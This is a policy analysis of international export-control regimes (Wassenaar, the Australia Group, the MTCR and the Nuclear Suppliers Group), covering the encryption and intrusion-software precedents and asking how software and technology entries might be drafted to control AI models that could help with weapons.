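At the December 1998 plenary, the 33 members replaced a broad control that had many exceptions with a specific one. Hardware and software would need a licence only if their keys were longer than 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market products. A translated announcement, *Export control for encryption technology loosened*, welcomed the result and noted that the members had not adopted "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a spare key. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees technical standards for the internet, saw the same changes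 as a tightening, and its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) "deplore" them for further limiting the availability of encryption software.

Both readings were partly right, because a specialised product with a 50-bit key no longer needed a licence. But a retail program with a 128-bit key, which the old note had exempted in most member states, now needed one. Public-domain software remained exempt from control.

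The 64-bit limit lasted two years. It had a validity note, or expiry clause, and the members removed both at the plenary that ended on 1 December 2000. Koops records that the EU changed its own law in March 2001. The United States followed in June 2002, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first allowed mass-market treatment for products with keys longer than 64 bits, subject to a 30-day technical review. Slow national implementation can therefore delay a relaxation as well as a new control.

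The exemption depends mainly on how a seller distributes a product. The version in Hong Kong law, which the city's Trade and Industry Department publishes, covers items that anyone can buy from stock without restriction, whether in a shop, by post, by telephone or electronically, as long as the buyer cannot easily change the encryption. This made sense for encryption, because officials can hardly control a program that is on sale everywhere. The same test would work badly for AI, because it could exempt a chatbot with millions of subscribers, however much help it gave with weapons.

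In December 2009, Wassenaar further relaxed its controls on products in which encryption is incidental. According to the US guidance in *Identifying Encryption Items*, a new note focused the controls on computing, communications, networking and information security. Many products with another main purpose, such as household appliances, could then be removed from the list.

The 56-bit threshold still applies to products outside the exemptions, including specialised security and networking equipment. The members also control tools for defeating encryption. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) still has a general note for information security alongside those for technology and software. In the United States, most encryption items qualify for a licence exception, though BIS may require a technical review or reports from the exporter.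 The controls began as a restriction on sales, but the government now uses them largely to learn what companies are selling.

### The dispute over source code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and a computer can turn into a working program. Publishing an encryption program's source code in effect exports the program to anyone able to compile it. In the 1990s American officials tried to stop this without restricting ordinary publishing.

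In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* without a licence, although it contained pages of printed source code. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department classed it as a munition. A foreign reader could type in the code from the book, so the rule mainly slowed people down.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 over the licence he needed to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge in California held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government changed the rules to let people publish encryption source code without prior review if they notified officials. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

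Export laws generally exempt published software. The United States had excluded encryption from this exemption but later largely dropped the exclusion, partly because of the lawsuits and partly because American companies were losing sales. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes an earlier relaxation, in which the government freed 56-bit products and stopped asking their exporters for key-recovery plans.

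### What the strict controls achieved

The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by a coalition of civil-liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption". The coalition opposed the controls, so it had a motive to stress the harm, but officials who wanted to read foreign messages would have considered the delay a success.

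The controls are less likely to have kept strong encryption from a capable government. Koops names Libya, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as typical targets, and all of them could have obtained public-domain software, which most member states did not control. It was also unclear whether the rules covered exports over the internet. After the 2000 plenary, the members said publicly that they still needed to understand "how and how much to control" intangible transfers. Intelligence agencies may know of messages they could read only because of the controls, but they have not published an account that would let outsiders judge.

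The weakened encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that tricked browsers and websites into using the "export-grade" encryption that American companies had built for foreign customers in the 1990s. Many sites still supported it, including some in the United States.

Encryption is an imperfect guide to AI because its methods were in textbooks and a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program alone. Training a leading AI model takes far more money and hardware, so a foreign buyer who is refused one has fewer alternatives. That difference would shrink if developers let anyone download comparable models.

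### The 2013 entries on intrusion software

The second case began with the Arab Spring of 2011, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. As Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), campaigners pressed Britain to restrict such exports, and human-rights groups sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya. Britain and France then each proposed controls at Wassenaar. According to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, the British proposal covered "Advanced Persistent Threat Software", a security-industry term for tools that stay hidden in a target's computer. The French proposal covered equipment that monitors internet traffic across a whole network.

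Governments already had some power over these products. Access Now, a digital-rights group, cites a report that Britain was controlling exports by Gamma, the company behind the spyware FinFisher. In the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), BIS said many of the newly listed items were already controlled because they contained encryption or code-breaking functions. For those products, the 2013 entries gave officials a more direct reason to require a licence.

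The members defined "intrusion software" by what it does. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as the sandboxes that isolate untrusted code. It must also do at least one of two further things:

- extract data from a computer or other network-capable device, or change data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

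The definition left out debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, software that protects copyright and software for tracking or recovering lost devices.

The 2013 entries controlled systems, equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself, which the members only defined. If a police force buys spyware to watch a suspect, the program that runs on the suspect's phone is intrusion software and needs no licence under these entries. The tool that builds the program, the server that delivers it and the console from which an officer commands it all need one. The control therefore applies to the vendor's product, and a traveller with an infected phone does not need a licence to carry it across a border.

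The third part was much broader. It covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, even though the members had left the software itself uncontrolled. In export law, "technology" includes information such as designs, instructions and technical know-how.

### How the technology entry covered ordinary research

Suppose a security researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's web browser. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that escapes the browser's sandbox and makes the computer run a command of her choosing. Her program is intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and carries out outside instructions. She then writes a report explaining how to build the program, and that report is technology for developing intrusion software.

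Under the draft American rule, she would have needed a licence to email that report to the German company, the only organisation able to repair the browser. If a colleague in the next office was an Indian citizen without permanent residence, explaining the method to him could have counted as a deemed export. The flaw was also a "zero-day", meaning that the browser's maker did not yet know of it, and BIS proposed to refuse licences by default for items with zero-day exploit capabilities. She could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the report, because published technology is exempt, but attackers could then have read it too.

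BIS confirmed in the draft that it read the entry broadly, saying that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Companies that pay researchers for private reports of flaws would have been among those most affected.

### From the American draft to the 2017 rewrite

BIS published the draft on 20 May 2015 and took comments until 20 July. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions apart from exports for the US government. Officials would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to certain commercial partners and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have considered other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. BIS could also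 have asked applicants for the relevant source code.

The Federal Register's page for the draft shows 264 comments, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) counts almost 300. Commenters objected that the text covered more than its drafters intended, that licences would burden legitimate business, and that the technology entry could cripple security research. Critics included the EFF and the security companies Symantec and FireEye.

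*Cyber surveillance* (2018), by the law firm Covington, lists defensive products that companies feared would need licences, including antivirus programs that update themselves and penetration-testing tools, with which a company attacks its own network to find weaknesses. The definition was hard to apply. An automatic updater, for example, changes the code of a running system to make it do something new, much as spyware does, but with the owner's permission. Just Security concluded that countries would struggle to write rules that covered the spyware FinFisher without also covering updaters and information about vulnerabilities.

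BIS published 32 answers to common questions about the draft, but these prompted further objections. In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would try to have them removed. Removal required the consent of the 40 other members. Her officials failed to get it in December 2016, even with technical experts from the security industry on the delegation, so the faulty entry stayed on the list.

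The members accepted a narrower text in December 2017. The entries now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of "operation" of it or "communication with" it. Defenders communicate with malicious code as part of their job, whereas commanding it is more characteristic of attackers. The members also exempted software that only installs updates with the permission of a system's owner or administrator.

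Two more exemptions from the technology controls dealt with research. One covers "vulnerability disclosure", which includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them. The other covers "cyber incident response", the exchange of information needed to deal with an attack. The Texan researcher could now email her report to Germany without a licence. CyberScoop quoted officials and experts who welcomed the change, including Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had worked on the new text.

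The definition of intrusion software stayed the same, and Hinck doubted whether the exemptions would help defensive tools that companies use for other purposes. Governments kept the right to check whether exporters qualified for the exemptions they relied on.

### The American rule of 2022

BIS published a new rule on 21 October 2021, nearly four years after the rewrite. It added the revised entries to US law together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the items to most countries without applying for a licence. Whether an exporter can use the exception depends on three things:

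- **The destination.** It does not cover a small group of countries under embargoes or comparable restrictions.
- **The customer.** It is generally unavailable for government customers in a wider set of countries that raise security concerns, and for many private customers in some of them. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies in those countries can still receive the hacking-related items.
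- **The use.** It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

The last condition most directly addresses the harm the 2013 entries were meant to prevent. A penetration-testing company can sell its tool to a Brazilian bank without a licence, unless it has reason to know that the customer will use it to hack a journalist's phone.

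BIS expected the rule to produce 170 additional licence applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520, based on about half an hour per application at $30 an hour. The estimate left out the cost of working out whether a licence was needed, which may be most of the expense for a complicated rule. One commenter called the estimate far too low, and BIS replied that nobody had provided a better one.

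The new rule drew only 12 comments, according to the Federal Register (2022). It took effect on 7 March 2022, after a 45-day delay, and BIS published a final version with small changes on 26 May. Some researchers still thought the exemptions were too narrow, because people in their field also share information about attacks that is not tied to fixing a particular flaw. BIS replied that much of this work needed no licence anyway and offered further guidance. It refused to drop the licence requirement for people acting on behalf of certain governments, and acknowledged that companies would sometimes have to check a researcher's affiliations before sharing a tool.

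The small number of comments suggests that the rewrite had met most objections, although some critics may have tired of the subject after six years. The United States took more than eight years to turn the Wassenaar decision into a working rule.

### The effect on the spyware trade

Licence statistics would be the most direct test of the 2013 entries, but there are few public figures for intrusion software. BIS's figure of 170 applications is a forecast and does not show how many it would refuse. Most of the evidence therefore concerns individual companies and countries.

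The EU put intrusion software on its control list in 2015, and at least two member states have used the resulting powers. In 2016 the Italian government withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export authorisation, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside Europe. In 2023, after the companies in the FinFisher group had become insolvent, prosecutors in Munich charged four of the group's former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. Prosecutors could bring that charge only because such sales required a licence.

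The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that other vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid national controls. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market. Investors moved money across borders in similar ways, which made it hard to tell who owned a company.

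Israel has been an important source of spyware but is not a Wassenaar member. Its law adopts Wassenaar's controls automatically, so its vendors were still regulated, but Israel decides for itself how strictly to apply the controls. According to Hinck, Israel tried in early 2016 to define intrusion software more rigorously, but within months it substantially reduced its licence requirements instead.

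Critics can reasonably say the entries failed. Reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern governments kept appearing after 2015, and the EU began revising its law in response. The United States did not apply the intrusion entries until 2022. In the meantime, the original wording threatened security researchers who had no part in the trade.

But some of the sales that campaigners condemn may have had official approval. Wassenaar's stated concern is the build-up of arms and military technology, and its members have never agreed to refuse spyware to governments that abuse human rights. When a government approves a sale to a friendly but repressive state, the sale reflects its own choice rather than a failure of the control procedure. The Italian and German cases show that a government willing to act can use the entries to restrict a company or prosecute its managers,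 but the entries do very little where the government prefers to sell.

That willingness might be greater for AI help with weapons, because few governments would knowingly license help with a biological weapon, whereas spyware vendors sell to police forces and intelligence agencies, often in friendly states. A leading AI developer might also find it harder to relocate than a spyware company with a few dozen engineers, but the developer's customers can still move. The Atlantic Council warns that restricted Chinese companies can already obtain American AI services through subsidiaries in Singapore, and that controls on named firms and countries will keep falling behind.

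### Wording an AI entry

The 2017 rewrite worked largely because it replaced a broad description of what a tool does with a narrower description of how an attacker uses it. A control on software "for designing biological agents" would repeat the original mistake, since vaccine developers also design parts of viruses. Drafters would do better to name a harmful function, such as making a listed virus spread more easily between people. A single measure like key length would be simpler still, but key length worked for encryption because each added bit had a known effect on an eavesdropper's task, and there is no comparable measure of how much a model helps with weapons.

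Defensive work needs an exemption from the beginning, especially if the entry covers technology as well as software. A safety tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and reports the method to the model's foreign developer, is in much the same position as the researcher in Texas, and her report would help a criminal too. An exemption for reporting dangerous behaviour to a developer would cover her, but it should probably also cover tests of safeguards that have not yet failed, because researchers found the 2017 exemptions too closely tied to particular flaws and incidents.

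Drafters could find some errors earlier by showing the text to the people it affects. Wassenaar's members negotiate in confidence, and BIS asked the American public about the intrusion entries 17 months after the members had adopted them. By then the United States could not change the text alone. A government that intends to propose an AI entry to the other members could first publish a draft and collect objections.

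Even a carefully worded entry would need correcting as AI models change. The intrusion entries took four years to revise, when relations with Russia were better than they are now and the other members were willing to compromise. A validity note, like the one on the 64-bit limit, would at least restrict how long a bad entry stayed in force. Without one, a single member could keep the faulty wording on the list, and other governments would have to reduce its effects through national exceptions, as the United States did for hacking tools.

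## Software controls in the biological, missile and nuclear lists

Members of other regimes besides Wassenaar also control software. Australia Group members require licences for software that runs certain DNA-making machines, and MTCR partners require them for software that helps engineers design large missiles. The Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly lists software for factory and test equipment. Governments wrote these entries without today's AI models in mind, but some entries depend only on what the software is for, so an AI tool built for the same purpose may already need a licence.

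### Software for machines that make DNA

A nucleic-acid synthesizer assembles DNA or RNA from a genetic sequence that the user enters as text, so a laboratory can obtain a gene without the organism that carries it. The Australia Group lists dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, but someone with a good enough synthesizer might make part of a listed item instead of buying it.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes synthesizers that are at least partly automated and designed to generate continuous strands of genetic code longer than 0.5 kilobases (500 letters). The same entry covers software designed for these machines if it is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". No other entry on the list covers software.

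Suppose an American company sells a synthesizer to a laboratory in Brazil, which is not a member of the group. The machine comes with a program that divides a gene's sequence into fragments and directs their assembly. The company needs a licence for both the machine and the program. If it later replaced the program with an AI assistant that took requests in plain English, it would probably need a licence for the assistant too, because the entry doesn't depend on how the software works.

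Most biological design tools fall outside the entry. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives as examples of these tools AlphaFold2, which predicts how proteins fold, and RFdiffusion, which designs new ones. Their developers did not build them to run synthesizers, although a user could later have the resulting designs made into DNA. A general-purpose agent also falls outside the entry because its developers did not design it to operate a synthesizer, even if it may be able to do so through the machine's ordinary controls.

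It is also unclear whether the group's definition of software covers model weights. The definition covers programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer. Model weights are numbers, so an exporter could argue that weights sent without the code that runs them are not software. A licensing officer might answer that the numbers have no use except as part of a program.

### Eleven months from draft to law

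The entry on synthesizer software began as an American proposal. In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public which emerging technologies might need controls. It received 36 comments on biotechnology, none of which addressed synthesizer software. American officials identified the software themselves and published a draft control on 6 November 2020. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2020), a user could run synthesizers with this software to generate pathogens and toxins without acquiring any controlled organism or genetic element.

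Only four respondents commented, according to the Federal Register. One worried that criminals could hack synthesizers to turn off built-in biosecurity screening if the operating software were easy to get. Another objected to the words "capable of" because an exporter might not know that a product could do something its makers never intended. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens would have been "far too narrow".

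The final text combines both tests. The entry covers few products because the software must be *designed for* a listed synthesizer. The software need only be *capable of* building genetic elements, so a vendor cannot avoid the control by marketing it for vaccine research. An entry with only the "capable of" test could cover any general-purpose model that gained that ability.

Australia Group delegates accepted the American text in May 2021, and BIS dates the group's final decision to 6 August. The American rule took effect on 5 October, eleven months after the draft, whereas the United States took more than eight years to put Wassenaar's decision on hacking tools into law. BIS also sought public comment on synthesizer software before the regime acted, but on hacking tools only afterwards.

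The comparison somewhat favours the Australia Group, because synthesizer software was a niche product. BIS expected no more than 15 extra licence applications a year, and exports to other members generally needed no licence. BIS did expect some deemed-export applications for foreign students and staff in American laboratories. A control on a general-purpose AI model would affect far more people and would presumably draw more comments than the four submitted on the synthesizer software control.

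The group has since widened the entry without changing the software text. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software* describes the 2021 control, which applied to synthesizers that could make strands longer than 1.5 kilobases with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 the group had cut the length to 0.5 kilobases and removed the error-rate condition, so software for less capable machines now needs a licence too.

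### Chemical software and the rule on technology

The group's chemical list provides less of a basis for controlling AI. The only software in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), dated 12 March, is dedicated software for toxic gas monitors, which detect chemicals. No software entry would come close to covering an AI model that proposed new poisonous molecules.

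Both lists also control technology, which the group defines as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. This can be technical data, such as plans and formulae, or technical assistance, such as instruction and consulting. Members control technology only if it is directly associated with a listed item or a chemical-warfare agent, and only as far as their national laws permit. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

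The list's examples of technical data include "models", alongside diagrams and blueprints. The drafters presumably meant physical or mathematical models of equipment, so that word alone would be a weak basis for prosecuting someone over an AI model. The case would be stronger for an AI model trained on unpublished data about producing a listed toxin, because its weights could contain specific information necessary for production and it would be directly linked to the toxin. A general-purpose model has no such direct link to any one item.

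A model's answers could also count as technology. A human consultant who emailed a foreign client unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin would be giving technical assistance, and a chatbot that gave the same instructions would be supplying the same information. Chatbots draw mostly on published text, which is exempt, but the exemption would not cover an unpublished production step that the model had derived. Answers of that kind might also give weapons developers the most help.

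The two lists treat new weapons differently. The biological technology rule applies to pathogens and toxins that the group already controls, while the chemical rule refers to chemical-warfare agents without requiring that the group list them. Read literally, the rules could require a licence for instructions for a newly invented nerve agent, but might not require one for instructions for a newly designed virus unless it contained genetic elements that the group controls. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns such novel weapons, so the biological rule may be weakest against the help that would matter most.

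### How the Australia Group changes its lists

A proposal on AI would pass through fewer formal stages in the Australia Group than in Wassenaar. Brockmann (2025) describes three parts of the group's procedure in *The Australia Group at 40*, a paper for the EU's network of non-proliferation think tanks.

Specialists from member states discuss scientific developments at the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting. The group used to convene its experts only when a technical subject was on the agenda, but later made the meeting permanent. A government could use the meeting to present evidence that an AI model helps with weapons development, and other governments could question that evidence.

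Licensing and policy officials then consider proposed changes at the Implementation Meeting, with technical or enforcement experts present when needed. The officials decide by consensus, and the annual plenary usually doesn't have to approve their decisions on the lists, whereas in Wassenaar every agreed text has to go to the plenary.

Under the silence procedure, each government has until a set date to object to a text that delegates have provisionally accepted. If none objects, the group adopts it, as it did with the synthesizer software entry. Any government can still veto a text, but one with mild doubts has to come forward to do so. The procedure also lets members change the lists between plenaries, which is useful because the group meets at most twice a year.

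The group's rules alone do not make agreement much easier than in Wassenaar, so any advantage has to come from members objecting less often. All 42 countries and the European Union have full voting rights. By the same rough formula as for the other regimes, a proposal would have a 42% chance of passing if each of the 43 participants independently objected 2% of the time, which is almost the same as in Wassenaar. If they objected only 0.5% of the time, the chance would be 81%.

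Australia Group members seem to object to list changes less often than members of other regimes. Brockmann finds that the group has been the most consistently able to reach consensus on such changes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated* summarises several of the group's recent decisions that the United States adopted in December 2024, including new controls on peptide synthesizers, the chemical dipropylamine and the toxin neosaxitoxin.

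The new items are all fairly easy to specify, whereas nobody can describe an AI model's contribution to a weapon so simply. A peptide synthesizer needs a licence if it can make at least one millimole at a time. Neosaxitoxin is a single named substance, and the group listed it because it is highly toxic and resists heat, according to the Federal Register (2024).

### How an AI model fares under the listing criteria

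Members use four published factors when they consider a new item. According to the Australia Group, they ask:

- whether anyone has used, developed or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons;
- whether the item has significant potential for such use;
- whether a control would hinder proliferation;
- whether governments could implement and enforce the control at reasonable cost and effort.

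These factors favour an AI proposal more than Wassenaar's criteria do. The sponsor could rely on a model's potential without showing past misuse. It also would not have to show that the item is hard to buy elsewhere, though foreign availability would still come up under the third factor.

Enforcement would be a problem too. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that growth in biotechnology has increased the volume of controlled transfers, particularly of software and technology. They also note that chatbots often misclassify products when given a control list, partly because entries contain several layers of conditions and exceptions. To apply the synthesizer entry, for example, an exporter has to check the length of the strands, the degree of automation, the purpose of the software, its capabilities and two exemptions. A small company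 that publishes a protein model might struggle to make such checks for every release.

The factors also describe software as "related" to dual-use equipment, and a biological design tool that runs on an ordinary computer is not obviously related to any listed machine. The members do not treat the factors as exhaustive, so they are free to go beyond them. Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024) reports that the members revised the factors in June 2024, so they could probably do so again if they wanted to list stand-alone software.

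### Two plenaries and one sentence on AI

The Australia Group's public statements give little sign that it is moving toward an AI control. Participants at its fortieth-anniversary plenary in Sydney in July 2025 discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2025). The statement from the June 2026 plenary in Paris repeated that sentence almost word for word (Australia Group, 2026). Neither statement mentions a proposal, a working group or a date for returning to the subject.

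Members made progress on the rest of the agenda, adding new items to the lists in 2025 and updating the lists again in 2026. The two statements are also about eleven months apart, as long as the United States took to turn a public draft of its control on synthesizer software into law.

The repeated sentence is still weak evidence of inaction. Brockmann notes that the group reuses large parts of its statement each year with only slight changes. Members keep their substantive work confidential, so the technical experts could be discussing draft text without outsiders knowing. The two years' statements name eight outside speakers, on subjects such as biotoxins, cyber-biosecurity and the Syrian chemical programme. No speaker's announced subject was AI, although the experts could have discussed it in closed session.

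Wassenaar members had agreed on the text of several controls before Russia blocked them, and some then adopted the text nationally. The Australia Group has no AI entry, and no comparable text from it on AI design tools has become public. Its members appear not to have agreed yet on what to control or why. Wassenaar's other members might face the same problem even if Russia left.

### Obstacles other than Russia

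Brockmann discusses why members hesitate to control emerging technologies in general. The features that would define a controlled item may still be changing. Governments want to support research and avoid losing business. They may also disagree about the risk, or doubt that a control would work when others can supply the same thing. Many therefore prefer to warn companies and universities and rely on catch-all controls until they know more.

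For AI, disagreement about the risk may be the largest obstacle. Much of the public evidence on recent models comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the Boston trial found no significant effect on its main measure. An official in Mexico or Switzerland who read both could reasonably ask for better evidence before accepting a licence requirement. Members could examine such evidence together at an existing group meeting, but a developer or its government would first have to share the test results.

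Business interests are harder to weigh. The United States generally requires no licence to export synthesizer software to other members, and members would probably treat an AI model similarly. If so, most buyers in Europe, Japan or India would notice little change. The controls would mainly burden companies selling to the rest of the world. Governments that hope to build their own AI industries would care most, and some could object even if they shared the concern about weapons.

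Brockmann also warns that members have limited staff for a growing number of forums. Governments increasingly adopt controls on emerging technologies alone or in small groups, and he names AI as one of the subjects that cut across the regimes. An official who is negotiating an AI control with a few allies may have little time to prepare one for the Australia Group. If the allies agree on a control among themselves, the group's larger membership may never consider it.

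### The reforms that Brockmann proposes

The group has not made a major reform in the past decade, according to Brockmann. He presented options for improving its work to the members at the Sydney plenary, a month after his paper came out. His proposals fall into a few areas:

- **Leadership.** The group should use its members' shared outlook to act where other regimes cannot.
- **Adherence and membership.** It should explain and expand the benefits for states that adopt its rules without joining. In the longer term, it should bring in emerging economies with active biotechnology sectors and mature export controls.
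- **Guidance.** It should publish its good-practice documents and write new ones, including advice for biotechnology start-ups on compliance and intangible transfers.
- **Technical assessment.** Members should assess emerging technologies together, make the results available and, where necessary, host extra meetings of the technical groups.
- **Controls beyond the lists.** The group should explain the limits of lists more openly and give more attention to other ways of controlling intangible transfers.
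- **Openness.** It should report on its activities more often and be more visible at United Nations and treaty meetings.

Extra technical assessment would help most with controlling AI. If members agreed on which kinds of model help with which stages of weapons work, drafters could base control entries on that finding, and members that prefer to warn exporters could use it too. Brockmann reports that members differ in how they apply controls to software and technology in the cloud, which guidance could settle. He does not propose an entry for AI or a change to the consensus rule.

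Albania and Montenegro declared in 2025 that they would follow the Australia Group's rules, as Kazakhstan had already done. Both are still waiting to join Wassenaar, but a country can adhere to the Australia Group's rules without anyone's consent. A country that did so could apply an AI control soon after the members agreed on one, although no one would check that it had.

The group could also use the biological list to address AI without requiring export licences. The list ends with items that do not need a licence under it but that experts want governments to mention when they warn industry about proliferation, such as fermenters smaller than 20 litres and agricultural drones with small payloads. Members could add biological design tools to these items without agreeing on a technical threshold. A developer would then have official notice that its product might interest a weapons programme,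 and would find it harder to claim ignorance if an obviously suspicious buyer appeared.

### Software for designing missiles

The MTCR's closest entry is Item 16 of its Annex, which covers software specially designed for modelling, simulation or design integration of large rockets and drones and their main subsystems. Modelling includes calculating the forces and heat on a vehicle in flight. Design integration means making the engine, airframe, guidance and other parts work together. The item belongs to Category II, so officials normally judge applications case by case.

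This entry depends on a weapon system and does not require a listed machine. A neural network trained to predict the heating of a long-range missile's nose cone could already need a licence, because it would replace a conventional simulation used for the same purpose and the entry does not specify how the software must calculate its answer. The Annex treats space launchers as rockets, so a similar tool for a civilian launcher could also be covered.

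A model for general engineering would normally fall outside the entry because its developer did not specially design it for missiles. An aircraft maker might use it to study airflow over a wing, and a missile engineer might use it to do the same for a fin. If the partners replaced "specially designed" with "capable of", the entry would also cover software for designing airliners and perhaps racing cars. A small addition could confirm that trained models count as software, but covering general-purpose systems would require a new kind of entry.

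The partners have changed the Annex in recent years, but not its software entries. The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023), issued in June, changed 13 numbered items. A November version made one change, as did the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), dated 14 March. All the changes concern equipment or materials. The partners, including Russia, could therefore still agree on technical amendments after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it is unclear whether Russia would accept a clarification about AI.

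### Nuclear software

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) concern items that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive, to fuel-cycle work outside international safeguards or to nuclear terrorism. The software on the list is much narrower in scope and is mostly for listed equipment, such as precision machine tools, measuring machines and equipment for balancing centrifuge rotors.

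Some entries define the software they control by its function. One covers software that lets electronic devices control a machine tool along five or more axes at once, which helps a manufacturer cut complicated shapes precisely. Another covers software and digital keys that unlock restricted performance in a frequency changer, a device that can control the speed of a centrifuge motor. A seller might limit the device to keep it below the licensing threshold, but a buyer with the right key could remove the limit, so the key needs a licence even though the limited device does not.

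An AI controller for a five-axis machine tool could fall under the existing entry. The rule on performance keys is also a precedent for AI, because developers limit models with safeguards that a small file or a modified copy might remove. But the rule relies on a measurable threshold for the unlocked device, and no such threshold exists for a chatbot.

The group defines technology much as the Australia Group does, as specific information required for the development, production or use of a listed item. It exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research. Unpublished advice on making a listed detonator could therefore count as technology, whether it came from an engineer or a model. The dual-use list covers components and production equipment but has no entry for a complete bomb, so advice on the physics of the explosion would be harder to control under it. National secrecy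 laws may restrict that information more than export controls do.

Software that helps assess a weapon can come under military controls instead. The EU's *List of Defence-Related Products* includes software specially designed to model or evaluate military weapon systems, and software for determining the effects of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI model built to estimate how many people a radioactive cloud would reach after a nuclear attack could fit the second description, though a general weather model would not.

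Russia has accepted at least one change to the nuclear group's software rules. A letter sent to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, on behalf of the group's members names Russia among the governments that had decided to amend the General Software Note on the dual-use list. The change predates the full-scale war, so it is better evidence of how the procedure works than of Russia's present attitude. Clarifying that AI controllers count as software for listed machines would be a similar amendment, but a control on models that help design the explosive itself would be a new kind of entry.

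### How well each list fits AI

| List | Closest software entry | What the entry depends on | AI tool that may already need a licence | Possible small change | Tool that would need a new kind of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group, biological | Software for listed DNA synthesizers | Listed machine and function | Assistant built for a listed synthesizer | Include software that prepares designs for such machines | Stand-alone design tool or general-purpose model |
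| Australia Group, chemical | Software for toxic gas monitors | Listed machine | Perhaps a model holding unpublished production know-how, as technology | None that would cover molecule design | Model that designs toxic molecules |
| MTCR | Modelling, simulation and design integration | Weapon system | Model trained to simulate or design a listed missile | Confirm that trained models count as software | General-purpose engineering model |
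| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Software for machine tools and other equipment | Mostly listed machine, sometimes function | AI controller for a listed machine tool | Name AI controllers in existing entries | Model that helps design the explosive |

The missile regime has the most useful wording for AI, because a tool can fall under Item 16 without being connected to any machine. The Australia Group has a stronger reason to act, and Russia has no veto there. Its members could adopt the missile regime's wording to cover tools specially designed to create listed pathogens or toxins. Few legitimate exporters sell such tools, so the entry would be fairly easy to defend but would restrict very little. Developers build the leading protein models and chatbots for general use, so the entry would not cover them.

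## Defining an AI model that should need an export licence

To control AI models with wider uses than purpose-built weapons tools, drafters need a test for which models require a licence. Exporters must be able to apply the test before sending anything, and officials must be able to check the result. For a pump or a laser, both can read the relevant figure from a data sheet. AI models have no such agreed figure, and the regimes' existing legal terms fit them badly.

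### Legal terms written for machines

The regimes control "technology", meaning specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product. The Wassenaar Arrangement limits this control to "required" technology, the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item's controlled performance. Suppose a list covers turbine blades that survive above a certain temperature. The recipe for the coating that protects them is required technology, and it stays under control even if a manufacturer also uses it on unlisted blades. A general handbook on casting metal is not required technology, even if the manufacturer uses it every day.

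The same weights in a general-purpose model produce answers about cooking, tax law and virology, and nobody can isolate the part peculiarly responsible for making a listed toxin. The US Commerce Department faced this problem in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences for its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, notes that the order did not identify any item for which the models were required. The US definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces that wording to at least 1996, before today's AI models existed.

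"Specially designed" is just as awkward, partly because its meaning varies. The Missile Technology Control Regime defines it most strictly, requiring that an item specially designed for a missile have no other function or use. A neural network that predicts the heating of a missile's nose cone might therefore fall outside Item 16 if engineers could also use it for a hypersonic airliner. Wassenaar uses the phrase throughout its list without defining it, so its members can classify the same model differently.

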